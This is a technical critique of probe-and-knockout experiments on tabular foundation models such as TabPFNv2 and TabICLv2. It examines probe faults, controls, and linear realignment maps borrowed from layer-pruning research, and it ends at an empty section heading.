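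I would not put much weight on that conclusion either, because the result for block 9 depends heavily on what was removed. The retrained-probe table covers knockouts of the MLP alone, but the frozen-probe knockouts are described sometimes as removing an MLP and sometimes as removing a whole block. If the frozen-probe experiment removed all of block 9, a matching retrained probe at layer 9 would repeat the clean probe at layer 8 and score 0.467. The readout gap would then be only 1.6 pp.

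TabPFNv2 normalises the output of each step, but this identity holds whether or not the skip includes that normalisation. According to Balef and colleagues, the normalisation has no learned parameters. Normalising a vector a second time therefore leaves it essentially unchanged.

The wording matters less for block 0, because layer 9 is many layers later and a probe retrained there cannot simply duplicate a clean probe.

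### Are the 11-dataset figures probe scores?

The 11-dataset table may also not contain probe scores at all. Besides the impossible losses for blocks 10 and 11, the baseline of 0.907 is suspiciously high for a layer-9 probe. One of the 11 datasets has random labels, so no predictor should score much above 0.5 on it. TabPFNv2 scores only 0.85 on another, vehicle, and 0.79 on a third, steel-plates-fault. Even if a probe matched the whole network on those two, it would need to average about 0.98 on the remaining eight to reach 0.907. That is plausible for the network but less plausible for a layer-9 probe, which averages 0.780 over the 49 datasets, compared with 0.854 for the network.

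If the figures are really the network's final accuracies, removing the MLP of block 9 would lower the network's accuracy by only 6.3 pp, while the accuracy of a frozen probe directly after the block falls by 32.9 pp. This would resemble ColEmb-0, where the frozen probe fails but the network does well. The rough figure of 40 pp for block 0 would then be the only retrained-probe result for TabPFNv2 classification.

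To settle this, Biloš and colleagues would need to report the clean, frozen and retrained accuracies for each TabPFNv2 block on all 49 datasets, with one clearly defined knockout. They have already done so for the column-embedding blocks.

### Why the TabPFNv2 probes score so low

The clean probes in TabPFNv2 also have low accuracy at early layers, so a retrained accuracy of 0.38 does not show that class information is gone. A probe trained on enough data from the same kind of rows should at least match the majority baseline, but the clean probe averages 0.394 at the input and is below 0.50 at most layers before layer 9.

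The likely cause is that Biloš and colleagues fitted the probes on context rows and scored them on query rows. In TabPFNv2, each row has a label cell, which is filled in context rows and empty in query rows. If the probe reads this cell, it can fit the context rows perfectly by using the supplied label. That rule does not work on query rows until some later block writes a predicted label into the cell.

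Their measurements at the input fit this explanation. The activations there have an effective rank of zero, which means the vectors they measured are all identical. A probe fitted on identical vectors would learn to predict the most common class and score about 0.50 on average. A probe fitted on labelled cells and then applied to identical empty ones would give every query the same answer, often the wrong one, and could easily average 0.394.

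On this view, the jump at layer 9 is where the query cells start to resemble labelled context cells. Class information may have been present in the query rows well before that. Balef and colleagues found that their separately trained decoders predicted well from early layers in all six models, while the original output head often did not. Their decoders are nonlinear, which could explain part of the difference from the linear probes.

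They also avoided the mismatch between rows in their own linear probes. They took half of the training rows out of the context, ran them through the model as queries, and fitted the probes on those. The fitting and scoring rows then had the same form, without supplied labels. However, this leaves a smaller context, which can weaken the model's predictions.

Refitting a TabPFNv2 probe on the context rows after a knockout does not remove the mismatch. If later blocks depend on block 0 to fill the empty label cells, the refitted probe will fail when block 0 is knocked out, even if the other cells still contain plenty of class information. The low retrained score is therefore only weak evidence that information was lost, and it is no evidence for a changed frame. This problem seems much smaller in TabICLv2, where the clean probe at the ICL input scores 0.812. If the problem does affect TabICLv2,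 its retrained score of 0.752 would be an underestimate.

### Does one TabPFNv2 block dominate?

The claim that block 0 has a special role also conflicts with the result Biloš and colleagues report on 10 datasets, a fall to 0.415 after knocking out "any block". If every block had this effect, every MLP would be critical, and the collapse after knocking out block 0 would not be unusual. In the 11-dataset table, however, knocking out block 0 has by far the largest effect, followed by blocks 5 and 6 at about 20 pp each and block 7 at 8.9 pp.

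The difference in datasets is unlikely to explain a conflict this large. The figure of 0.415 also can't be an average over blocks, because the 12 losses in the block-by-block table average only 9.5 pp. It could be the result for the worst block, since knocking out block 0 reduced accuracy to 0.443, which is fairly close, in another experiment on 10 datasets with the same baseline of 0.874. It could also be the result of zeroing all 12 MLPs together. Neither interpretation fits their conclusion that the MLP computation at every layer is essential.

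Independent evidence favours the block-by-block table. Balef and colleagues skipped whole layers of TabPFNv2, including attention, on 49 binary classification datasets they chose themselves. Skipping an early layer reduced performance the most, while skipping a middle or late one reduced it little or not at all. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. A knockout that pushed every prediction in the same direction could sharply reduce accuracy without changing this ranking, so their result does not completely rule out a collapse in accuracy.

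In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt replaced up to about 94% of the blocks in tabular foundation models with a fitted linear map while preserving performance. This is another reason to doubt that the nonlinear computation in every MLP is essential. Unlike zeroing an MLP, however, their method puts something in place of what it removes.

So block 0 probably is unusually important in TabPFNv2, even though the probes do not show that it sets a coordinate frame. Balef and colleagues reach a similar view of early layers by comparing how well different models tolerate losing their first transformer layer. The original TabICL and LimiX-2M, a small tabular model, tolerate the loss better than the others, and both process their inputs more extensively before that layer. LimiX-16M, a larger relative without the same preprocessing, depends more on its first few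 layers. Balef and colleagues conclude from this that early layers mainly convert the encoded input into a form the rest of the network can use.

This comparison makes it more plausible that block 0 does preparatory work. But more extensive input processing could make the first layer less important either by putting the data into the right format or by computing useful features that other models have to compute in their first layer. Only the formatting explanation would support the coordinate-frame account, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from this comparison because the models differ in too many other respects.

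## Checks that the comparison must pass

Much of the doubt about the TabPFNv2 results comes from the probes rather than the network. Researchers can catch most probe faults with a few easy checks, several of which use only numbers the experiment has already produced.

### A clean probe with nothing to lose

Biloš and colleagues also compared frozen and retrained probes in the regression version of TabICLv2, on ten datasets with five seeds. Their probe was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They report these values of R-squared for probes at the last ICL block:

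| Block knocked out | Network | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| ICL block 0 | 0.731 | −0.881 | −0.006 |
| ICL block 6 | 0.781 | −0.692 | −0.273 |
| ICL block 11 | −1.16 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| ColEmb-2 | 0.71 to 0.78 | −0.610 | −0.275 |

For ICL block 0, the retrained probe recovered no signal. Its R-squared was −0.006, which is no better than predicting the mean target for every row. The clean probe found no signal either, as its mean squared error was 1.47 times that of predicting the mean. The readout gap of 0.875 therefore measures only how much worse the frozen probe did than the retrained one, and isn't evidence of a changed coordinate frame. Biloš and colleagues' conclusion that a fresh probe can "recover most of the linearly decodable signal" doesn't hold for this block.

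Biloš and colleagues attribute the negative clean score to the network's nonlinear output head. Nonlinearity could explain a score near 0, but not one far below it, since a linear probe with enough data could set its weights to zero and predict the mean. More likely, the probe overfitted, or the scoring rows differed from the fitting rows. The activations are informative, since Biloš and colleagues got an R-squared of 0.577 in a separate test by predicting each query's target from the five context rows with the most similar final activations.

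That nearest-neighbour method would be a better basis for the comparison. A frozen version would look up altered query vectors among clean context vectors, and a retrained version would look them up among altered context vectors.

A weak clean probe can also hide damage, as in the early layers of TabPFNv2. Knocking out block 0 lowers the frozen probe's accuracy directly after that block by only 1.5 percentage points, but the clean probe scored just 0.307 there.

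One remedy is to keep only the datasets on which the clean probe clearly beats the majority baseline. Researchers should choose those datasets using different random splits from the ones they report. Otherwise they will tend to pick datasets where the clean probe scored well by chance, and the knockout will seem to do more damage than it did.

### A retrained probe that scores below the frozen one

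With unlimited data and a fit that maximises accuracy, a retrained probe cannot do worse than a frozen one. A clearly negative readout gap is therefore a sign that the refitting went wrong. In the classification version of TabICLv2, this happens at layer 11, directly after the last ICL block:

| Block knocked out | Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Readout gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColEmb-0 | 0.827 | 0.824 | −0.3 pp |
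| ColEmb-1 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.0 pp |
| ColEmb-2 | 0.704 | 0.602 | −10.2 pp |
| ICL block 0 | 0.854 | 0.852 | −0.2 pp |
| ICL block 5 | 0.830 | 0.827 | −0.3 pp |
| ICL block 11 | 0.855 | 0.859 | +0.4 pp |

Gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise, but the gap for ColEmb-2 is much larger. Biloš and colleagues' frozen probe is a linear rule, and it classifies 70.4% of rows correctly on the altered late activations, about 20 percentage points above the majority baseline. This refutes their inference, drawn from the retrained score of 0.602, that those activations no longer organise the classes linearly.

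The frozen score also limits how much decodability the knockout can have removed. Some linear rule still reaches at least 0.704, so the accuracy available to linear rules has fallen by at most about 15.5 pp from the clean probe's 0.859. The retrained score suggests a loss of 25.7 pp, which exceeds this limit.

In a more extreme case from the regression experiments, the frozen probe has an R-squared of −0.626 after a knockout at site 5, and the retrained probe has −2.81. Biloš and colleagues say this matches their other regression results, but the difference between the probes has the opposite sign here, because retraining made the probe much worse.

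Refitting can fail for at least three reasons, one of which is too little data. Both probes use the same number of rows, but the clean classes may be far enough apart for a few hundred rows to locate the boundary, while the altered classes overlap and need many more. The frozen probe still benefits from having learned its directions from the easier, clean data.

The penalty on large weights could also make the retrained probe worse. Suppose a knockout makes every activation ten times smaller. The retrained probe then needs weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the squared penalty 100 times larger. Training may instead produce smaller weights that classify less well. A frozen two-class probe with no offset would still give the same answers, because dividing every score by ten doesn't change its sign.

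The third cause is the mismatch between context and query rows that probably affects the TabPFNv2 probes. If a knockout weakens the class signal that the network computes from the features, a retrained probe will rely even more on the labels supplied in the context rows, which don't help on query rows. A frozen probe was fitted before the knockout, when the class signal was stronger, so it may give that signal more weight and do better than the retrained probe.

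This third explanation seems the most likely for layer 11. At the ICL input, the vectors are just as long and come from the same tables, yet the retrained probe beats the frozen one by 19.7 pp. A shortage of rows is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

Researchers could reduce the first two problems by choosing the penalty separately for clean and altered activations, using held-out fitting rows. They could also penalise the retrained probe for moving away from the frozen weights, rather than for having large weights. A strong penalty would then return the frozen probe, so the retrained probe would rarely do much worse than the frozen one. Neither remedy helps if the fitting rows contain labels that the scoring rows lack.

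### Which rows train the probe

Besides their two conflicting descriptions of the classification probes, Biloš and colleagues say that they fitted the regression probes on query rows.

People who use TabPFNv2 to produce features for other classifiers have also encountered the mismatch between context and query rows. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025), in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, call the two groups' output vectors "non-comparable" because query rows have only a dummy label. To fix this, they split the training rows into, for example, ten folds. They run one fold through the model as unlabelled queries, with the other nine as context, and repeat until every training row has a vector computed without its own label.

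They tested this on 29 classification datasets, fitting a logistic regression to each kind of vector and ranking the results together with TabPFNv2's own predictions:

| Method | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Up to three layers combined, with folds | 2.24 |
| Layer 12, with folds | 2.45 |
| TabPFNv2's own predictions | 3.12 |
| Ordinary extraction, without folds | 3.43 |
| Layer 9, with folds | 4.72 |
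| Layer 6, with folds | 5.03 |

With folds, a linear classifier on the last layer did better on average than the model itself. Biloš and colleagues found the opposite, with their clean probe scoring 0.602 after the last block and the network scoring 0.854. They also trained a small nonlinear network on the final activations, with a hidden layer as wide as the one in the model's own output head. It averaged 0.598 on 42 datasets, about 25 pp below the model. Since the model's own head can read the class from the final query vectors, the information must be there, and the new classifier failed to learn to use it.

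The mismatch between rows probably explains part of this failure, but perhaps not all. Ordinary extraction ranked only slightly behind TabPFNv2 in Ye and colleagues' test, and ranks don't show how much accuracy differed.

Later projects have adopted the same solution. *TabFORGE* (2026), on a model for generating synthetic tables, uses folds to extract TabPFN vectors for training rows. *TabOmics* (2026), on a model for biological tables with many columns, uses ten folds with similar class proportions. It also notes that the context still changes from fold to fold and is never quite the full context that real test rows receive.

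*Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) reports a more surprising result for TabPFN v2.5, a later version. Classifiers trained on its row vectors did better when every row had a dummy label than when the training rows had real labels and the test rows had dummies. Removing all the real labels apparently did less harm than supplying them only for the training rows.

In a knockout experiment, researchers would run the folds twice, once on the intact network and once with the block switched off. They would fit the frozen probe on the clean vectors and the retrained probe on the altered ones, then score both on the altered vectors of the real query rows.

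The benchmark that Biloš and colleagues use already includes a dataset with random labels, which is a simple test for leaked labels. If a probe scores much above 0.5 on that dataset's held-out context rows, it must be picking up the supplied labels.

### How much the raw input already gives away

After the ColEmb-2 knockout, the retrained probe at the ICL input scores 0.752. Biloš and colleagues got similar scores on the same 49 datasets without any network, by applying a nearest-neighbour classifier to the raw features: 0.749 with one neighbour and 0.776 with ten. The retrained score may therefore mean only that enough of the original table passed through the damaged network, rather than that the class information survived.

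The fall in decodability from 0.812 to 0.752 is larger than the clean probe's lead of about 4 pp over nearest neighbours on the raw features, which score 0.772 with five neighbours. The fall looks small next to the 31 pp between the clean probe and the majority baseline. Measured against nearest neighbours, however, the knockout removed everything that the early stages had added to the readability of the classes. That would fit a block that computes useful features at least as well as it would fit one that only sets a coordinate frame.

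The comparison is only suggestive, because logistic regression and nearest neighbours are different classifiers. Nearest neighbours can follow curved class boundaries that a linear rule cannot, but they give full weight to irrelevant columns. The choice of classifier can affect the score more than the knockout does. On the intact ICL input, assigning each row to the class with the nearest average vector scores 0.735, 7.7 pp below logistic regression on the same activations.

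A fair control would fit the same logistic regression to the raw features, using the same rows, seeds and method for choosing the penalty. If the control scored about 0.75, the retrained probe's score would be no evidence that any of the network's computation survived. If it scored 0.65, about 10 percentage points of the retrained probe's score would reflect something the damaged network still contributed.

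The jump at layer 9 only brings the clean TabPFNv2 probe level with nearest neighbours on the raw table, a simple method that doesn't use the network. Before the jump, the probe does much worse than this baseline, which is another reason to doubt that its early scores measure how much class information is present.

### Controls for what the probe can learn by itself

A good probe score reflects both the activations and the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated the two with a control task. They first probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They then assigned each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe could succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call the part-of-speech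 accuracy minus the random-tag accuracy selectivity.

| Probe and activations | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the nonlinear one can memorise far more. A probe on the untrained network is nearly as accurate as one on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. But the probe on the untrained network is less selective, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words.

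The clean and retrained probes use different activations, and a difference in how easily these can be memorised could also distort a decodability loss. If a knockout made individual inputs easier to recognise, the retrained score could stay high even though the network had lost its more general representation of the label.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to these control tasks. Its probe scored 74.48% on random word tags, which should have made it the least selective of the probes tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Assigning tags at random doesn't guarantee that the activations lack the information the task requires. If the activations clearly identify the word, a high control score partly reflects them, not just the probe.

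A table has no close equivalent of a recurring word, since most rows appear only once. A more recent control for language models is easier to adapt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in ROC-AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position.

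In tabular data, the corresponding nuisance is whatever a simple classifier can predict from the raw features. Researchers could group rows that get similar predictions from such a classifier and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe that beat this control would be using information beyond those predictions.

A network with random weights is another useful control. Biloš and colleagues say they report this control wherever they report a probe accuracy, but their knockout tables omit it. For ColEmb-2, a random-weight copy of the early stages would show how well a probe can do when those stages have learned nothing. If that probe also scored about 0.75, we could learn very little about the trained network from the label's survival.

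More flexible probes need enough data to be informative. Biloš and colleagues fitted several probes to the final activations of TabPFNv2, on ten datasets with one seed. The linear probe averaged 0.719, the one with four hidden layers 0.587, and a nonlinear kernel classifier 0.406. They conclude that a nonlinear probe could extract no further class structure from the activations. But these flexible classifiers should be able to approximate a linear rule, so their lower scores suggest that they were poorly fitted. On iris, a network with three hidden layers scored 0.967 and the linear probe only 0.667. This is evidence against their conclusion, though one seed and 30 scoring rows are too few to settle the question.

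### Uncertainty across datasets

An average over datasets needs an interval that reflects how much the datasets differ. Biloš and colleagues describe a sensible way to compute one, which is to average over seeds within each dataset and then repeatedly resample the datasets' paired differences. They give no such intervals for the ColEmb-2 probes.

The precision of the 6.0 pp decodability loss depends on how much the loss varies across the 49 datasets. If its standard deviation were 5 pp, a 95% interval would run from about 4.6 to 7.4 pp; if it were 15 pp, the interval would run from about 1.7 to 10.3 pp.

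The 11-dataset table for TabPFNv2 includes standard deviations. If these describe variation between datasets, the loss of 6.3 pp for block 9 has an approximate 95% interval of 1.5 to 11.1 pp. The loss for block 7 is larger, at 8.9 pp, but its interval just includes zero.

Even these calculations treat the datasets as independent, but some overlap. The benchmark's breast_cancer and wdbc are the same data under two names, and its six "mfeat" datasets describe the same handwritten digits in different ways. Resampling whole families of related datasets would avoid counting the same evidence more than once.

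### Faults in the measuring setup

The last checks concern where and how the experimenter measures activations. Jiang recommends probing and intervening on the same vector. An experimenter who reads Mamba's stored running total by mistake gets a vector that differs from the true residual stream after the block by 31% of the stream's length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. Jiang avoids this by using the same code to read and change the stream.

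The TabICLv2 regression results contain an example of such a mismatch. Knocking out ICL block 11 ruins the network's predictions, yet the frozen and retrained probes both score exactly the same as the clean probe. Biloš and colleagues explain that they fitted the probe on activations from before the block. The knockout could not affect those activations, so the unchanged scores give no information about its effect. Checking that the clean and altered activations differ at the reading point before fitting any probes guards against this mistake.

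The choice of layer can create false differences too. In Jiang's small Mamba models, probes for bracket depth reached 100% accuracy at several consecutive layers, so the "best layer" depended on small chance differences in training. In some runs it was layer 2, where removing the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12–14%. In others it was layer 3, where the same operation caused no reduction. Averaging these results would make the models look inconsistent when only the layer being measured had changed.

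Jiang's rule selects the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum. For knockouts, researchers should apply a rule like this to the clean activations before looking at the altered ones. In TabPFNv2, it would select layer 10 instead of layer 9. The frozen probe's accuracy would then fall by 29.9 percentage points after the block 0 knockout, rather than 37.6.

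Standardised features need care as well. Many pipelines divide each entry of the activation vector by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. To apply the probe's weights to the original activations, the researcher has to divide them by the same standard deviations:

w_original = w_standardised / σ

An entry that barely varies can therefore receive a very large weight. Jiang checks for this by comparing how much the activations vary along the probe's direction with how much they vary along random directions. If the ratio is below three, he does not interpret the effect of removing that direction. In a pretrained Mamba model tested on whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, the ratio averaged only 1.0. Removing the direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but this does not show that the model could do the task without the information.

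The same scaling can make a frozen probe fail for a trivial reason. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the intact network and a weight of 1 after standardisation, which is a weight of 100 on the original scale. If a knockout shifts that entry by 0.1, the probe's score moves by 10, enough to override every other entry. A retrained probe would correct for the shift, so the readout gap would be large even though the change might hardly affect the later blocks.

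## Does the rest of the network fail to read what survives?

Biloš and colleagues write of TabPFNv2 that "class information survives but in a frame the rest of the network cannot read", and they interpret the ColEmb-2 knockout in TabICLv2 similarly. Even if the probes were faultless, a frozen score and a retrained score would not be enough to support this conclusion.

### The argument and its hidden assumptions

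The argument has four steps:

1. Knocking out the block lowers the network's accuracy.
2. The frozen probe fails on the altered activations.
3. A retrained probe recovers most of the lost accuracy.
4. Therefore the information survives, in a frame that the downstream network cannot read.

Steps 1 to 3 are measurements. Step 4 also requires assuming that the frozen probe and the downstream network fail for the same reason, and that the downstream network needs the label the probe decodes.

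The best argument for treating the frozen probe as a stand-in for the later blocks is that both were fitted to clean activations and neither can adapt to altered ones. If the label can no longer be read along the direction that the probe uses, it may well also be unreadable along the directions that the later blocks' fixed matrices use.

However, a probe for two classes uses only one direction, while later blocks can use many at once. In the ColEmb-0 knockout, the frozen probe fell by 23 percentage points and the network by less than 3, so the assumption can fail badly.

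It is also more plausible for one model than for the other. A linear classifier fitted to the final activations nearly matches the network in TabICLv2, but in TabPFNv2 it scores only 0.617, against 0.854 for the network. The simple rule that best mimics TabPFNv2 is a vote at block 9, in which each context row votes for its own label, weighted by the attention it receives from the query row:

p(c) = average over heads of [sum of the attention weights on context rows with label c]

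This vote scores 0.804, and its probabilities have a mean correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. It would be a better frozen reader for TabPFNv2 than a linear probe. After knocking out block 0, a researcher could check whether block 9 still puts most of its attention weight on context rows of the right class.

The relevance assumption is safest near the output. These networks are trained to predict the label, so the vectors that reach the output head must determine the prediction. In earlier layers, the rest of the network may depend on something else, such as vectors that make similar rows easy to match, and a probe may find the label even when that property is missing.

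Language models can also carry decodable content that they barely use. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained models to keep chosen content readable by linear probes. Replacing the activations that held this content hardly changed the models' behaviour. If a knockout damaged such a model, decoding that content with a retrained probe would do little to explain the damage.

### What "a different frame" can mean

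"Frame" covers several kinds of change, which should do different amounts of harm. In this table, h is a clean vector with 512 entries, the length of the row vectors in TabICLv2.

| Change | Altered vector | Numbers needed to specify it | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + c | 512 | Differences between vectors |
| Uniform rescaling | s·h | 1 | Angles and relative distances |
| Rescaling of each entry | hD, with D diagonal | 512 | Which entry holds which quantity |
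| Rotation or reflection | hQ, with QᵀQ = I | 130,816 | Lengths, angles and distances |
| General invertible linear map | hA | 262,144 | Whether a linear rule can separate the classes |
| Nonlinear recoding | g(h) | No fixed number | Possibly nothing that a linear rule can use |

Uniform rescaling does little direct harm to a pre-norm block, because normalisation cancels it. Rotation could be disastrous, because the block's matrices would pick out the wrong directions. The term "change of frame" is more useful if it covers only affine changes, which are linear changes plus a shift. If it also covered nonlinear recoding, the claim would be almost empty, because any scrambling that preserves information would qualify.

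With this restriction, the claim makes a testable prediction. Suppose the knockout turns h into h̄ = hA + c, where A is invertible, and the clean probe computes the score hw + b. A new probe with weights A⁻¹w and offset b − cA⁻¹w gives exactly the same scores on the altered vectors:

h̄A⁻¹w + b − cA⁻¹w = (hA + c)A⁻¹w + b − cA⁻¹w = hw + b

With enough data and no penalty on large weights, a pure affine change should therefore cause no loss of decodability. The ColEmb-2 knockout caused a loss of 6.0 percentage points. Limited data or the weight penalty might explain that loss, but if neither does, the knockout did more than make an affine change.

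### Frames that drift during training

Dingeto's study shows a frame change that is more than a rotation. It tested probes on small language models that kept training after the probes were fitted. Within 1,500 more training steps, the old probes' performance had fallen to near chance. Dingeto then ran the old and new versions of each model on the same inputs, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map from one to the other without labels. The map restored the probes' original performance. It also worked between models trained separately from different random seeds, for a total of nine successes in nine cases.

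To find out what kind of change the map was correcting, Dingeto fitted simpler maps in three of these cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Corrections of rank 1 or 4, which can change the vectors along only one or four directions, recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery took a non-orthogonal correction of rank 16 to 64, which stretches or skews the vectors as well as rotating them. Only one of the three cases involved continued training, and the other two compared different seeds, so the exact figures may not be typical.

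The study also includes a case where realignment would not help. When Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions, retrained probes lost accuracy too, although the model's perplexity did not change. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but the result shows only that linear probes could no longer recover it.

During drift, the whole network continues to train and its later layers adapt to the new frame, so the network can still work well while the old probe fails. After a knockout, the later blocks stay as they were, so it is more plausible that they fail along with the probe. Researchers have to test the blocks directly to find out whether they do.

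### Repairing the activations and running the network

A more direct test is to fit a realignment map and let the downstream network do the reading:

1. Run the intact and altered networks on the same calibration inputs, and store their activations at one point after the knockout.
2. Fit a map that turns each altered vector into an estimate of the matching clean vector.
3. Run the altered network on new inputs, apply the map at that point, and pass the result to the unchanged downstream blocks.
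4. Compare the accuracy with that of the intact network and the unrepaired one.

This test needs neither hidden assumption, because the reader is the downstream network and the measure is its own task.

Engineers already do something very similar to make language models smaller. They delete several layers and insert a linear map to repair the gap. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, derive the map that minimises the squared error. Let each row of X be the vector that enters the first deleted layer for one token, and let the matching row of Z be the vector that enters the first surviving layer in the intact model. After the deletion, the surviving layer receives X instead of Z. The aim is to find the matrix W that minimises

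‖XW − Z‖²

Write W = I + M, where I is the identity matrix, and let Δ = Z − X be everything the deleted layers would have added. Then XW − Z = XM − Δ, so the task is to predict the missing updates from X. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

2Xᵀ(XM − Δ) = 0

XᵀX M = XᵀΔ

M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΔ

The last line requires XᵀX to be invertible. In practice, Yun and colleagues add a tiny constant to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, they use 65,536 tokens of ordinary text to fit a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. They do not train any part of the model.

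They compare their map with two earlier repairs. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, blame much of the damage on scale. Their method, LinearPatch, computes one factor for each entry k of the activation vector:

d_k = (average size of entry k after the deleted layers) / (average size of entry k before them)

A few tokens have enormous entries, so a single factor doesn't suit every token. The full version of LinearPatch therefore rotates the vectors to spread those entries out, rescales the vectors, and rotates them back. The resulting map is HDHᵀ, where H is a fixed rotation and D is diagonal with positive entries. It can stretch vectors along preset axes but cannot perform a general rotation. When Chen and colleagues multiplied all the factors by a common number, perplexity rose sharply as that number moved away from 1, which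 is good evidence that scale matters.

In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev and Ali (2025) fit a linear map that approximates the deleted blocks and merge it into the remaining weights. The map acts on the output of the last MLP before the deleted blocks, whereas the map in *Ghosted Layers* acts on the whole residual stream.

Yun and colleagues tested these methods after deleting seven consecutive layers of the 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the average over nine multiple-choice benchmarks, on which uniform guessing would score about 36%.

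| Model | Accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.77% | 6.24 |
| Seven layers deleted | 42.60% | 2,301 |
| LinearPatch, scaling only | 50.46% | 110.9 |
| LinearPatch, with rotation | 53.27% | 57.3 |
| ReplaceMe, least squares | 59.68% | 29.7 |
| Ghosted Layers | 60.01% | 21.4 |

One linear map recovers 17.4 of the 25.2 points lost, or 69%. LinearPatch recovers about three-fifths as much by stretching the vectors along fixed axes. Ghosted Layers is slightly more accurate than ReplaceMe, but that difference could easily be noise, though the difference in perplexity is larger.

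Most of the damage in this case was therefore linearly repairable, at each position separately. This does not hold for deletions in general:

| Model | Layers deleted | Points lost | Points recovered by the full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 of 32, consecutive | 25.2 | 17.4 (69%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 of 32, chosen for their small effect on perplexity | 18.1 | 3.9 (21%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 23.1 | 9.2 (40%) |
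| Qwen3-14B | 13 of 40 | 28.5 | 2.1 (7%) |

In the Qwen model, a linear map repaired almost nothing. The deleted layers may have moved information between positions or computed nonlinear features, and a linear map applied to each position separately can do neither. The map may also have fitted many unimportant entries well and a few important ones badly, since squared error does not depend on what later layers use.

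Training the map on the model's output instead of the activations partly addresses this last problem. Yun and colleagues did this for the first deletion in the table, keeping all other weights fixed. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.8%, which still left about a quarter of the loss.

### Does the map realign or recompute?

A serious objection to treating these repairs as changes of frame is that the least-squares map predicts Δ, the total output of the deleted layers, so it could be computing part of what those layers computed. Shopkhoev and Ali present their map this way, as an approximation of the blocks they removed, while Chen and colleagues present theirs as the correction of a mismatch. The success of a linear map is compatible with both descriptions.

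Suppose the residual stream holds (a, b, 0), and a block writes a + b into the third entry, which later blocks read. Skipping the block leaves the third entry at 0. A linear map can restore (a, b, a + b) exactly, and the network then works as it did before. It is true both that the map put existing information where later blocks can read it and that it did the addition the block used to do.

The test is still informative despite this objection. A map that acts on each position separately cannot add information that the altered vector lacks. If the map restores the network's performance on new inputs, the altered vectors must have contained enough information for the task, and the downstream network was not using it properly, which is most of what "cannot read" means. It remains unclear whether the block merely set a format or computed something useful that happened to be linear.

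Restricted maps can help separate these possibilities. A rotation can move a quantity to a new direction but cannot copy it. For example, it cannot turn (a, b, 0) into (a, b, a + b) for every a and b, because rotation preserves length and the second vector is usually longer. If a rotation and a shift repair the network almost as well as a full linear map does, a change of frame describes the damage well. If only the full map works, the missing block probably also built new combinations of existing quantities.

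The best rotation Q minimises ‖XQ − Z‖². Since ‖XQ‖ = ‖X‖ for any rotation, this is the same as maximising the trace of QᵀXᵀZ. The singular value decomposition XᵀZ = USVᵀ gives the solution Q = UVᵀ, which may include a reflection. To allow for a shift, the researcher subtracts the average vector from X and from Z before fitting and adds the clean average back afterwards.

Yun and colleagues tested maps that keep only part of M on the seven-layer deletion. Keeping only the symmetric part, which mainly stretches vectors, gave an accuracy of 57.2%. Keeping only the antisymmetric part, which acts like a rotation when M is small, gave 55.2%, and keeping only the diagonal gave 43.9%. But they took each part from the full solution without refitting it. The scaling-only version of LinearPatch is also diagonal, and it reached 50.5% because Chen and colleagues set its factors directly. A fair comparison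 would fit each restricted map separately.

A researcher could also limit the rank of the correction, as Dingeto did, or penalise the map for departing from the identity. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, use this kind of penalty in their study of transformers that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images:

‖XW − Z‖² + λ‖W − I‖²

Their λ is only 10⁻⁶, which stabilises the calculation but hardly restricts the map. Raising it step by step would show how large a correction the network needs.

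Their results are more useful for judging whether such maps generalise. Maps fitted on 100 scenes from two datasets also reduced the damage on new scenes and on two other datasets, so they had not only memorised the calibration scenes.

Zhang and colleagues also found that patch tokens, which represent parts of an image, generally needed a different map from the few special tokens that have other roles. Suppose the correct repair is to multiply one kind of token by 1 and the other by −1. If both kinds carry equal weight, the best shared map multiplies everything by 0 and destroys the signal. The failure of a shared map is therefore weak evidence against a change of frame, because different positions may have different frames.

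### Applying the test to tabular models

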